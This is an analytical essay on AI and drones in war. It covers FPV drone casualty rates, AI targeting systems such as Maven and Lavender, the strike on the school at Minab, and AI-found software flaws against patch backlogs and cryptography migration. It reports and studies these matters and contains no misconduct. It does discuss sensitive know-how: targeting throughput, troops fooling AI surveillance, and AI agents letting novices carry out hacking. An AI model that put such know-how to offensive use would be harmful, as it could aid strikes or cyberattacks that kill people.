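According to Euromaidan Press, Russia suffered about 39,300 casualties in June 2026 and launched 301,000 FPV drones that month, while Ukraine launched 50 percent more, or about 450,000. If Ukraine's drones caused 90 percent of the Russian casualties, they caused about eight casualties per hundred launched, the same as Biddle's figure for artillery. At 60 percent, the figure is about five. These are Ukrainian numbers, and many drones attack vehicles or buildings, so the close match may be a coincidence. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that one drone causes far more casualties than one shell did in 2023.

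Biddle's measure therefore seems to remain valid for drones, but it leaves out how many weapons an army can afford and their range. An army that launches three times as many drones, with the same number of casualties per hundred drones, causes three times as many casualties.

### The case for a military revolution

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) bases the case for a revolution largely on price. One Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeded, the same money would buy 13 hits. Ukraine can make four million drones a year, more than six times the American output of 155 mm shells.

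Cheap, accurate weapons also weaken an old argument for concentrating troops. In Frederick Lanchester's model of aimed fire, from the First World War, a force's power grows with the square of its size, so 200 soldiers are worth four times as much as 100. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, developed a different model for missiles, which arrive in salvos:

**targets lost = (accurate shots − shots intercepted) ÷ hits needed per target**

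Suppose that 20 accurate drones attack ten vehicles, that each vehicle can stop one drone, and that one hit disables a vehicle. Ten drones get through, enough to disable all ten vehicles. If the vehicles are scattered and the drone crews find only two, the other eight survive.

Davis calls the resulting problem the "mass effect". An army still needs many soldiers in one place to take or hold ground, but gathering them makes them easier to attack. The soldiers therefore have to approach separately, assemble briefly for the assault and scatter again. CSIS describes a "kill zone" 20 to 40 kilometers wide along the front. A soldier who walks 15 kilometers through it at two miles an hour is exposed for almost five hours. Bloch's attackers had to cross 300 yards.

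Davis has the stronger argument about tactics, because neither side can assemble and supply its forces as it did in 2022. But drones have not made attacks impossible. Ukrainian mechanized troops surprised the Russians in Kursk in August 2024 and advanced quickly, though they could not hold the ground. Biddle could still be right about casualties per round, because a revolution in how armies move need not make each weapon deadlier.

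### Why fast learning did not keep losses low

Each side's learning offset the other's, as happens in the decay model when new threats also arrive faster. Bolton and Nagl write that Russia copied Ukrainian drone innovations and in some cases outpaced them. Soldiers were harder to hit when they spread out, but drones were cheap enough to make even a small group worth attacking.

Soldiers who learned to avoid massed assaults still had to attack. CSIS finds that infiltrating in small groups avoids catastrophic losses in any one assault, but drones catch many soldiers on the way, and the attacks never stop. In the main offensives of early 2026, both armies advanced only 50 to 90 meters a day, about as slowly as at the Somme. Armies had covered 3,000 to 7,000 meters a day in the opening phase of the invasion. Minefields and fortifications caused part of the slowdown.

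The length of the war also added to the losses. CSIS estimates Russian casualties in 2026 at 30,000 to 34,000 a month. Assuming a force of 700,000, that is about 0.15 percent a day, or 55 percent of the force over a year, which is close to the American rate in 1918.

Russian commanders' choices kept their soldiers exposed. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps that Russian officers given a deadline can no longer stop a failing attack. The corps is fighting those officers, so it is hardly neutral. But CSIS also describes Russian headquarters sending soldiers forward to draw fire that reveals Ukrainian positions, while Ukraine usually keeps its infantry out of the kill zone. Many of the Russian soldiers are also poorly trained.

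The timing of the losses also suggests that the number of attacks matters. *Rosstat leaks* (Shukiurov, 2026) finds that recorded Russian deaths peaked at over 19,000 in May 2025, during an offensive toward Pokrovsk and fighting in the Kursk and Belgorod regions. Late registration may still move that peak. Ukraine's claimed record in November 2026 also came during heavy Russian attacks, while the two governments negotiated in Abu Dhabi.

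### What each predictor got right

The offense-defense balance explains the war's slow movement and long duration well. CSIS concludes that the war heavily favors the defender, and Ukrainian attacks have been as slow as Russian ones. The start of the war also fits the theory's most dangerous case, in which leaders wrongly expect an easy conquest. Bolton and Nagl list Russia's misjudgment of Ukrainian capabilities among the main causes of the invasion. But the defender's advantage does not explain changes in daily losses. Defenders have had the advantage since 2023, yet Ukraine claimed about 2,270 Russian losses a day in November 2026, more than twice the average for the whole war.

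A forecaster who looked only at how fast one army adapted would have expected its losses to fall. The gap between the two armies' speeds is a more promising predictor. The ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses is uncertain, but if CSIS is right that it moved sharply in Ukraine's favor in early 2026, Ukraine's drones and Russia's loss of access to Starlink, a satellite internet service, may explain the change.

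Neither predictor could have forecast the total number of deaths, which depended on President Putin's willingness to continue the war and on Russia's ability to recruit about 27,000 soldiers a month.

### How much of the drone force uses AI

No reliable figure exists for the share of drones that use AI. CSIS describes a major increase in AI-enabled systems but gives no percentage. Davis reports that some low-cost drones use AI to spot and track vehicles or to guide the final approach. Most of the computing happens at ground stations, because a powerful processor would drain a small drone's battery in seconds. A pilot may also steer a drone by hand toward a target that software found, so the share depends on what counts as using AI.

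Knowing what share of drones had AI guidance would not be enough to work out their share of casualties. If one drone in ten had AI guidance and each of those caused twice as many casualties as a drone without it, AI-guided drones would account for about 18 percent of drone casualties. Most drone casualties in Ukraine are therefore evidence about cheap, precise, remotely piloted weapons and cannot by themselves show how deadly AI makes a war.

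## AI in targeting and command: use ahead of doctrine

AI has changed how armed forces choose targets more than how they steer weapons. The main American targeting system, the Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports to suggest targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes on Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. If armed forces use such systems before they have worked out how to check the suggested targets, the casualties of doctrinal lag may be civilians instead of soldiers.

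### How a target becomes a strike

Soldiers call the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result of an attack the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* argues that AI is useful here because modern war demands fast decisions from a growing mass of information. The sequence has roughly six steps:

1. Collecting data. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted messages produce more material than analysts can study. AI picks out objects such as vehicles.
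2. Proposing targets. Software combines the sources and ranks what it finds.
3. Checking. Analysts confirm what is at the location, how recent the evidence is and whether civilians are nearby.
4. Approving. A commander decides whether the strike is lawful and worthwhile.
5. Striking. Aircraft, missiles or drones attack, if possible before the target moves.
6. Assessing. Analysts study what the weapon hit and whom it killed.

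AI has sped up the first two steps most. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, cites an American intelligence official who said that image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes an exercise in which 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

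The time available for checking each target is

**minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each one works ÷ targets proposed**

Suppose 20 analysts each spend 12 hours a day checking targets proposed by software. They have 144 minutes per target if the software proposes 100 a day, about 14 minutes if it proposes 1,000, and less than three if it proposes 5,000. At 5,000 a day, the force would need 1,000 analysts to restore the 144 minutes, and it would then lose most of the labor that AI had saved.

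### Gaza

The Israeli military used an AI system called the Gospel to produce potential targets in Gaza. A second system, Lavender, at one stage identified 37,000 people by their apparent links to Hamas and Islamic Jihad, according to Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*. An intelligence source told the Guardian that they spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". One person working at that speed could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with about three years of full-time work at ten minutes per target.

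The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that an Israeli check of a sample found about 90 percent of Lavender's identifications correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The magazine also reported that officers could accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. This rule of engagement would have killed civilians even if Lavender had made no mistakes. AI may have multiplied those deaths by identifying many more people as targets. The Gaza Health Ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead by the end of 2025, but its figures do not separate civilians from fighters or show which strikes began with an AI recommendation.

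### Iran and the school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the United States, alongside Israel, began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

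The American total passed 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That is far below the 5,000 a day that Maven could process, so the supply of targets probably did not limit the campaign. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in late November.

On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, but Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

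The mistake began years before the war. The school building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval base until a wall separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but American databases still listed the site as military in 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes the failure to the analyst's missed note and to computer systems that did not communicate with each other.

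In the weeks before the war, planners reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). That left analysts with much more to review. The targeting platform warned that some of its intelligence was old (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). Sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*).

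Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from old information. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, relays another Bloomberg report, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts as factors.

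Old data can cause this kind of error without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military office and their databases did not show the embassy's new location. A slower campaign using the same database might also have hit the school at Minab. AI probably added to the risk by letting planners prepare so many targets at once, but people decided to ignore the warnings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a breach of the duty to take all feasible precautions, which applies whatever software a military uses.

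The American government had also weakened its protections for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the government ended a program in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. It also reports that the government broadened the categories of permitted targets and lowered the level of approval for lethal force. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Cooper's command cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Any of these changes could have raised civilian deaths even in a campaign without AI.

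The military learned unevenly from Minab. Analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which intelligence analysts normally review all the evidence. One official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage. But Cooper's command restricted access to the investigation's interviews, and those interviews might have helped officers who were still planning strikes.

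The software changed faster. By September the command and Palantir, which builds Maven, had made dozens of changes to it, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still cannot correct the military's official databases, where the Minab error originated.

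### Early use and late adoption

Epic Fury fits Kreps's argument that AI has broken the old pattern of slow adoption. She describes four ways AI reaches combat quickly: official programs with senior backing, military exercises, units that improvise with commercial tools, and updates to systems already in use. India deployed an AI air-defense network called Akashteer in 2024 before fully settling the procedures. Ukrainian developers updated Delta, a system that combines battlefield data, within days instead of months.

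Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a military that is still slow. The study groups the obstacles into eight bottlenecks, with autonomous drones as its main case.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Shadow drones with Apache helicopters until 2025, although units had started leaving the drones behind |
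| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones within two years and delivered hundreds |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older drone |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer puts the cost of building drones in the United States at 100 times the cost elsewhere, because of limits on Chinese parts |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 |
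| Integration | A warship captain fighting Yemen's Houthis in 2024 postponed an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

Steckler expects that a war against an equal opponent would ease most of these bottlenecks, but that missing technology and factories would still take time to develop and build. The military would also have to redesign its doctrine, training and supply system while fighting.

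Kreps and Steckler partly measure different things. Kreps looks at the time from research to first use, and many of her examples are software that can run on existing computers. Steckler looks at how long a whole force takes to adopt a technology, including hardware that has to be built, tested and repaired. Kreps also draws her examples from systems that reached combat, and leaving out stalled projects makes adoption look faster.

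Work on Maven began in 2017, and American forces were using it in conflict zones by that December, so Kreps is right that AI can enter combat very early. But Maven does not show that doctrine has caught up any faster than it did with older weapons. The Pentagon made Maven a formal program with long-term status only in March 2026, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, and more than eight years after its first use the military still had no reliable way to stop commanders from striking on old data.

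Late adoption and early use harm different people. An army that adopts a weapon late leaves its own soldiers without something that might have protected them, as may have happened to the warship's crew. If it uses a weapon before its doctrine is settled, the operators are still learning when to trust it, and their mistakes can kill civilians or their own side. Bomber forces between the world wars had a different problem, because their aircraft could not carry out their doctrine.

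Kreps proposes common rules for acting on AI recommendations, which would help allies whose systems now use different thresholds. Operators could act at once on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones for human review, and collect more evidence on low-confidence ones. These rules would not necessarily have saved the school at Minab, because software can assign high confidence to a conclusion drawn from an outdated record. Kreps also wants every recommendation to carry its date and supporting evidence. Commanders could then see when data was old, but this would help only if they acted on it.

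### Numbers, hiding and command

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation break war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and attack and defense in cyberspace. They suggest that the American military use AI to exploit mass, deception and mission command, in which a commander sets the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it.

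The argument for quantity uses Lanchester's model from the First World War, in which a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* gives an example in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones. To match them, 100 expensive drones would each have to be about 90 times as effective. AI makes large numbers more practical if it removes the need for a skilled pilot for every drone. Ukraine has not reached that point, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

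Replacing crewed aircraft with drones could reduce military deaths, because nobody dies when one drone destroys another. But the surviving drones can then attack soldiers and cities. A government that risks fewer of its own people may also be more willing to fight, which would raise the probability of war.

Daily casualty rates fell as weapons improved, mainly because troops took cover and dispersed. Better detection would make both less protective, and AI can search images for hidden troops much faster than people can. But troops can learn to fool it. Steckler recounts that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data.

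Deception that protects soldiers can endanger civilians. Suppose that software scans 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. It detects 95 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It will flag 95 military buildings and 198 civilian ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged buildings are civilian. If the enemy disguises its headquarters as houses, the attacker may lower the threshold for flagging a building to catch them, and the software will then flag more homes.

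AI could strengthen centralized command by giving one headquarters a view of the whole battlefield. That could prevent units from firing on each other, but a single bad database entry could mislead the whole force. Units that wait for instructions are also in danger when the enemy jams their communications. Mission command lets them take cover or withdraw on their own, much as dispersed infantry learned to do. With AI, however, mission command also means many more people decide when to trust a recommendation, which Kreps warns can fragment authority. More soldiers might survive under decentralized command, but civilians might lose the protection of a review at headquarters.

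### Does AI reduce civilian harm?

The answer depends on two numbers:

**civilian deaths = strikes × civilian deaths per strike**

If AI halves civilian deaths per strike but quadruples the number of strikes, civilian deaths double. The extra strikes could still save lives overall if they ended the war sooner, but they had not ended the war in Iran by late November.

AI could reduce harm by catching signs that people miss, as they did at Minab. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school had its own website. Software could compare old and new images of every target and hold back any that had changed until someone explained the differences. AI can also improve guidance. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, although strike precision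 remains low.

Most of these benefits have not yet been realized. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He said that civilian deaths often came from assumptions nobody had challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures will repeat the same mistakes faster. He thinks checking the results afterward matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

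Critics also argue that errors build up along the kill chain. Heidy Khlaaf, in AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, describes algorithms that feed into one another and operators who tend to accept the result. If three such algorithms are each right 95 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86 percent of the time. A careful reviewer could catch many of the errors, but not with only a few seconds to check each case.

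A 2019 strike in Syria is a rare case of a specific detection being traced to AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars, reports that during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm. Without Maven the vehicle might have driven past, though a person judged it a threat. According to Drone Wars' *Killing By Code*, the United States has accepted that a civilian died in strikes it carried out with Maven's help in February 2024.

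Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The investigation's title links the arrival of AI to an increase, but the targeting rules and the number of strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that the American government had relaxed its targeting rules for parts of Somalia in March 2017. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* counts at least 38 American airstrikes in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 61 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians without AI. A fair test would compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven, but the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided in those years.

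## AI-enabled cyber conflict: the race between discovery and repair

AI speeds up the search for software flaws much as it speeds up the search for targets, and people again have trouble acting on everything it finds. Attackers use these flaws to break into computers. Developers can release a patch that fixes a flaw, but a hospital or power company stays vulnerable until it installs the patch. This delay is the cyber counterpart of doctrinal lag, because the protection exists before organizations use it.

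### The exposure window

The exposure window opens when an attacker learns how to use a flaw in a system, since a flaw that nobody knows about does no harm. It closes when the system's owner installs a patch or blocks the attack in another way, such as by turning off the vulnerable feature.

**exposure window = day of protection − day attackers can first use the flaw**

A patch can also open the window, because it shows attackers what the developers changed. In the invented example below, attackers learn of a flaw from its patch, and days are counted from the software's release.

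| Event | Without AI | AI, slow installation | AI, fast installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find the flaw | Day 300 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Developers release a patch | Day 360 | Day 44 | Day 44 |
| Attackers can use the flaw | Day 380 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| The organization installs the patch | Day 403 | Day 87 | Day 54 |
| Exposure window | 23 days | 42 days | 9 days |

In the middle case, AI helps developers find the flaw ten times as fast and repair it in two weeks instead of two months. The software is safe after 87 days instead of 403. But the exposure window nearly doubles, because attackers need one day to exploit the patch instead of 20, while the organization still takes 43 days to install it. If attackers had found the flaw themselves on day 20, while developers were still unaware of it (a zero-day), the window would be 67 days with slow installation and 34 with fast installation.

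### When more discovery helps the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, asked what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, they imagine software with *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed:

**usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)**

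If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to have nine that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has nine again, and if both find everything, none are left. More searching therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares this to guarding a border, where slightly larger armies on both sides let the attacker send more soldiers through the gaps, but much larger ones let the defender close them.

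The model assumes that a defender who finds a flaw has also fixed it everywhere. If defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker has A × (1 − f × D/N) usable flaws. The table compares complete repair (*f* = 1) with *f* = 0.26, because organizations in Verizon's 2026 data had fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix 26% |
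|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 44 |
| 90 | 9 | 69 |
| 100 | 0 | 74 |

If both sides search equally, the number of usable flaws starts to fall only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. In this version of the model, the offense-defense balance depends on how well organizations adapt, so these two predictors are hard to separate in cyber conflict.

If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender. But the model has a fixed number of flaws, while developers keep adding more as they write new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous for such reasons, but they expected defenders to gain in the long run if their tools could find most flaws faster than developers introduced new ones.

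### Attackers sped up and defenders slowed down

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 in 2024 and about −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means the attacks came before the patch, on average.

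The average can understate the value of patching. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches are released and a tenth flaw 160 days before its patch, the average is −7 days, yet prompt patching would have stopped the attacks on nine of the ten. The average also leaves out most flaws, because they have no confirmed attacks. Rapid7, a security vendor, found confirmed attacks on only 0.8 percent of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, though the share was below 0.1 percent in 2022.

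Meanwhile, organizations became slower to fix security flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports on a yearly study of security breaches covering 13,000 organizations. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, and the share of known exploited flaws that organizations had fully fixed fell from 38 percent to 26 percent. The 43-day median presumably covers only flaws that organizations eventually fixed, so the typical flaw may stay open much longer.

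Verizon attributes the slowdown to the growing number of flaws. The median organization had about 50 percent more critical flaws to deal with than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied over a billion repair records for Verizon's study, but it also sells tools for managing repairs.

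AI probably caused little of this, because organizations were already falling behind when AI-found flaws began to arrive. Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, and Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### What AI has changed for each side

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, recorded the same count in May.

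| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because developers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. Humans had not yet checked another 30,000 or so possible flaws. A released patch also protects only the users who install it.

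Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, said that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Some volunteer developers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches, complained that the company withheld the details outsiders would need to check its figures, and denied that its model was better than others at finding flaws.

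Anthropic's explanation in May was partly that many patches were still to come, because developers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. By November this explained little, since even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, about 60 percent of those reports would still have been open. Some of the open reports may have been false alarms or bugs that developers chose not to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches.

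Organizations repaired flaws much faster when they found them in code they controlled. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, and businesses used a Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. These organizations, like the armies that absorbed new weapons fastest, had little need to reorganize.

For attackers, AI has mainly reduced the need for skill. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, AI agents solved a set of hacking exercises in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that showed no knowledge of cybersecurity. Some of the exercises had defeated fairly skilled people using the chatbots of 2025. But exercises like these have no defenders. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, the AI company Hugging Face detected intruders almost instantly with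 the help of its own AI agents. Fast detection can limit the damage even when a flaw has not been fixed.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. The danger may be greatest for organizations that are slow to improve their security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers used to limit how many of these organizations were attacked, and that AI removes that shortage.

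Experts expect attackers to gain more at first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can shorten most steps of an attack, whereas installing patches requires teams to coordinate and avoid breaking anything. It suggests AI could favor defenders in the longer term. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many advantages for each side and finds no single answer to which side AI favors.

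The RAND study of four military competitions presents a more hopeful view of defense. According to ScienceBlog's description of its cyber chapter, AI could help developers write code with far fewer flaws. That would avoid the installation problem for new software, but not for the old software that hospitals and utilities may run for decades. AI security tools also give attackers a new target. Burdette and his colleagues on the RAND team recommend cyber resilience, the ability to keep operating after an attack succeeds.

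### Replacing weak cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings revealed a large exposure problem for which the repair already existed. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

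The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024. Those standards are designed to resist future quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Discovery and repair were therefore both complete, and only migration to the new standards remained. NIST's 2024 draft schedule allowed some older methods until 2035.

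On December 2, the US government urged organizations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. Eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027, with an earlier deadline for critical systems. Both are rich software companies that had known about the weaknesses before almost anyone else, yet they still expected to need up to seven more months. Organizations with less money and older equipment will probably take much longer.

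An earlier migration supports this expectation. In 2005 researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. A better method had existed since 2001. In 2017 another team produced two different files that gave the same SHA-1 result. Even so, NIST does not plan to retire SHA-1 completely until the end of 2030.

For secret information, even a completed migration may come too late, because an enemy can store encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the condition for trouble as

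**years the data must stay secret + years to migrate > years until attackers can break the old method**

If a government's messages must stay secret for ten years but its encryption will hold for only five, replacing the encryption in three years still leaves a problem. Messages sent before the replacement could be read while they still need to be secret, and a patch cannot protect them. How dangerous the new weaknesses are depends on when someone else finds them, which Anthropic and OpenAI cannot control.

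### The cost of patching in a hurry

Installing patches faster has its own risks. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). But the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, so the National Security Agency's is the only clear case of harm from hurried patching that week.

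In July 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals it could measure, but did not measure harm to patients.

Suppose installing a patch immediately carries a 2 percent risk of an outage, and ten days of testing reduces this to 0.5 percent. If an outage and an attack would do equal damage, testing is worthwhile as long as the risk of attack is below 0.15 percent a day. AI may push the daily risk above that level by helping attackers. Installing patches sooner would then make sense, even though it would cause more outages. AI could also speed up testing, which would reduce both risks.

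### From an intrusion to a death

A cyberattack can kill if it interrupts something people need to stay alive and no backup works in time. The best evidence comes from ransomware, which locks an organization's data and demands payment to unlock it.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) linked ransomware attacks on American hospitals to the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older people. Because hospitals under attack send many new patients elsewhere, which changes their mix of patients, the study examined patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. It compared them with patients at other times and at hospitals without an attack. About three in 100 hospitalized Medicare patients normally die in the hospital, but about four in 100 did during an attack. The study estimates that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare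 patients from 2016 to 2021. This estimate excludes patients with other insurance and those whose ambulances were diverted to other hospitals.

A ransomware attack can also disrupt nearby hospitals. Dameff and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego during a month-long attack on a neighboring health system. Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent compared with the previous four weeks, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31. Pham and colleagues (2024) found that cardiac arrests at the neighboring hospitals rose from 21 to 38. Among patients whose hearts had stopped outside the hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent, then recovered after the attack. The drop is alarming, but there were so few patients that a handful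 of different outcomes would change it greatly.

Microsoft had released a patch 59 days before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many British hospitals had not installed it. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found that admissions at infected hospitals fell by 6 percent, with no detectable rise in deaths. The disruption lasted about a week, and the study could have missed a small increase in deaths.

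Attributing a particular death to an attack is harder. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at a Düsseldorf hospital forced her ambulance to drive to another city. German prosecutors dropped a homicide investigation because they could not show that the delay had been decisive. In 2025 a London hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a blood test during a ransomware attack the year before had contributed to a patient's death.

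Evidence on the harm from power cuts comes mostly from accidental ones. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the blackout of August 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, a 28 percent rise in deaths while it lasted. Power cuts can stop home medical equipment, elevators, air conditioning and heating.

Operators of water systems usually have more time to react, because treated water takes hours to reach customers and they test it on the way. In 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, reported that an intruder had briefly raised the level of a caustic chemical at a treatment plant before an operator reversed the change. A former city manager later said that an employee had probably done it by mistake. Transport operators usually respond to a failure by stopping service. Grounding every flight is expensive but keeps planes out of danger, whereas a failure in ambulance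 dispatch puts patients at risk within minutes.

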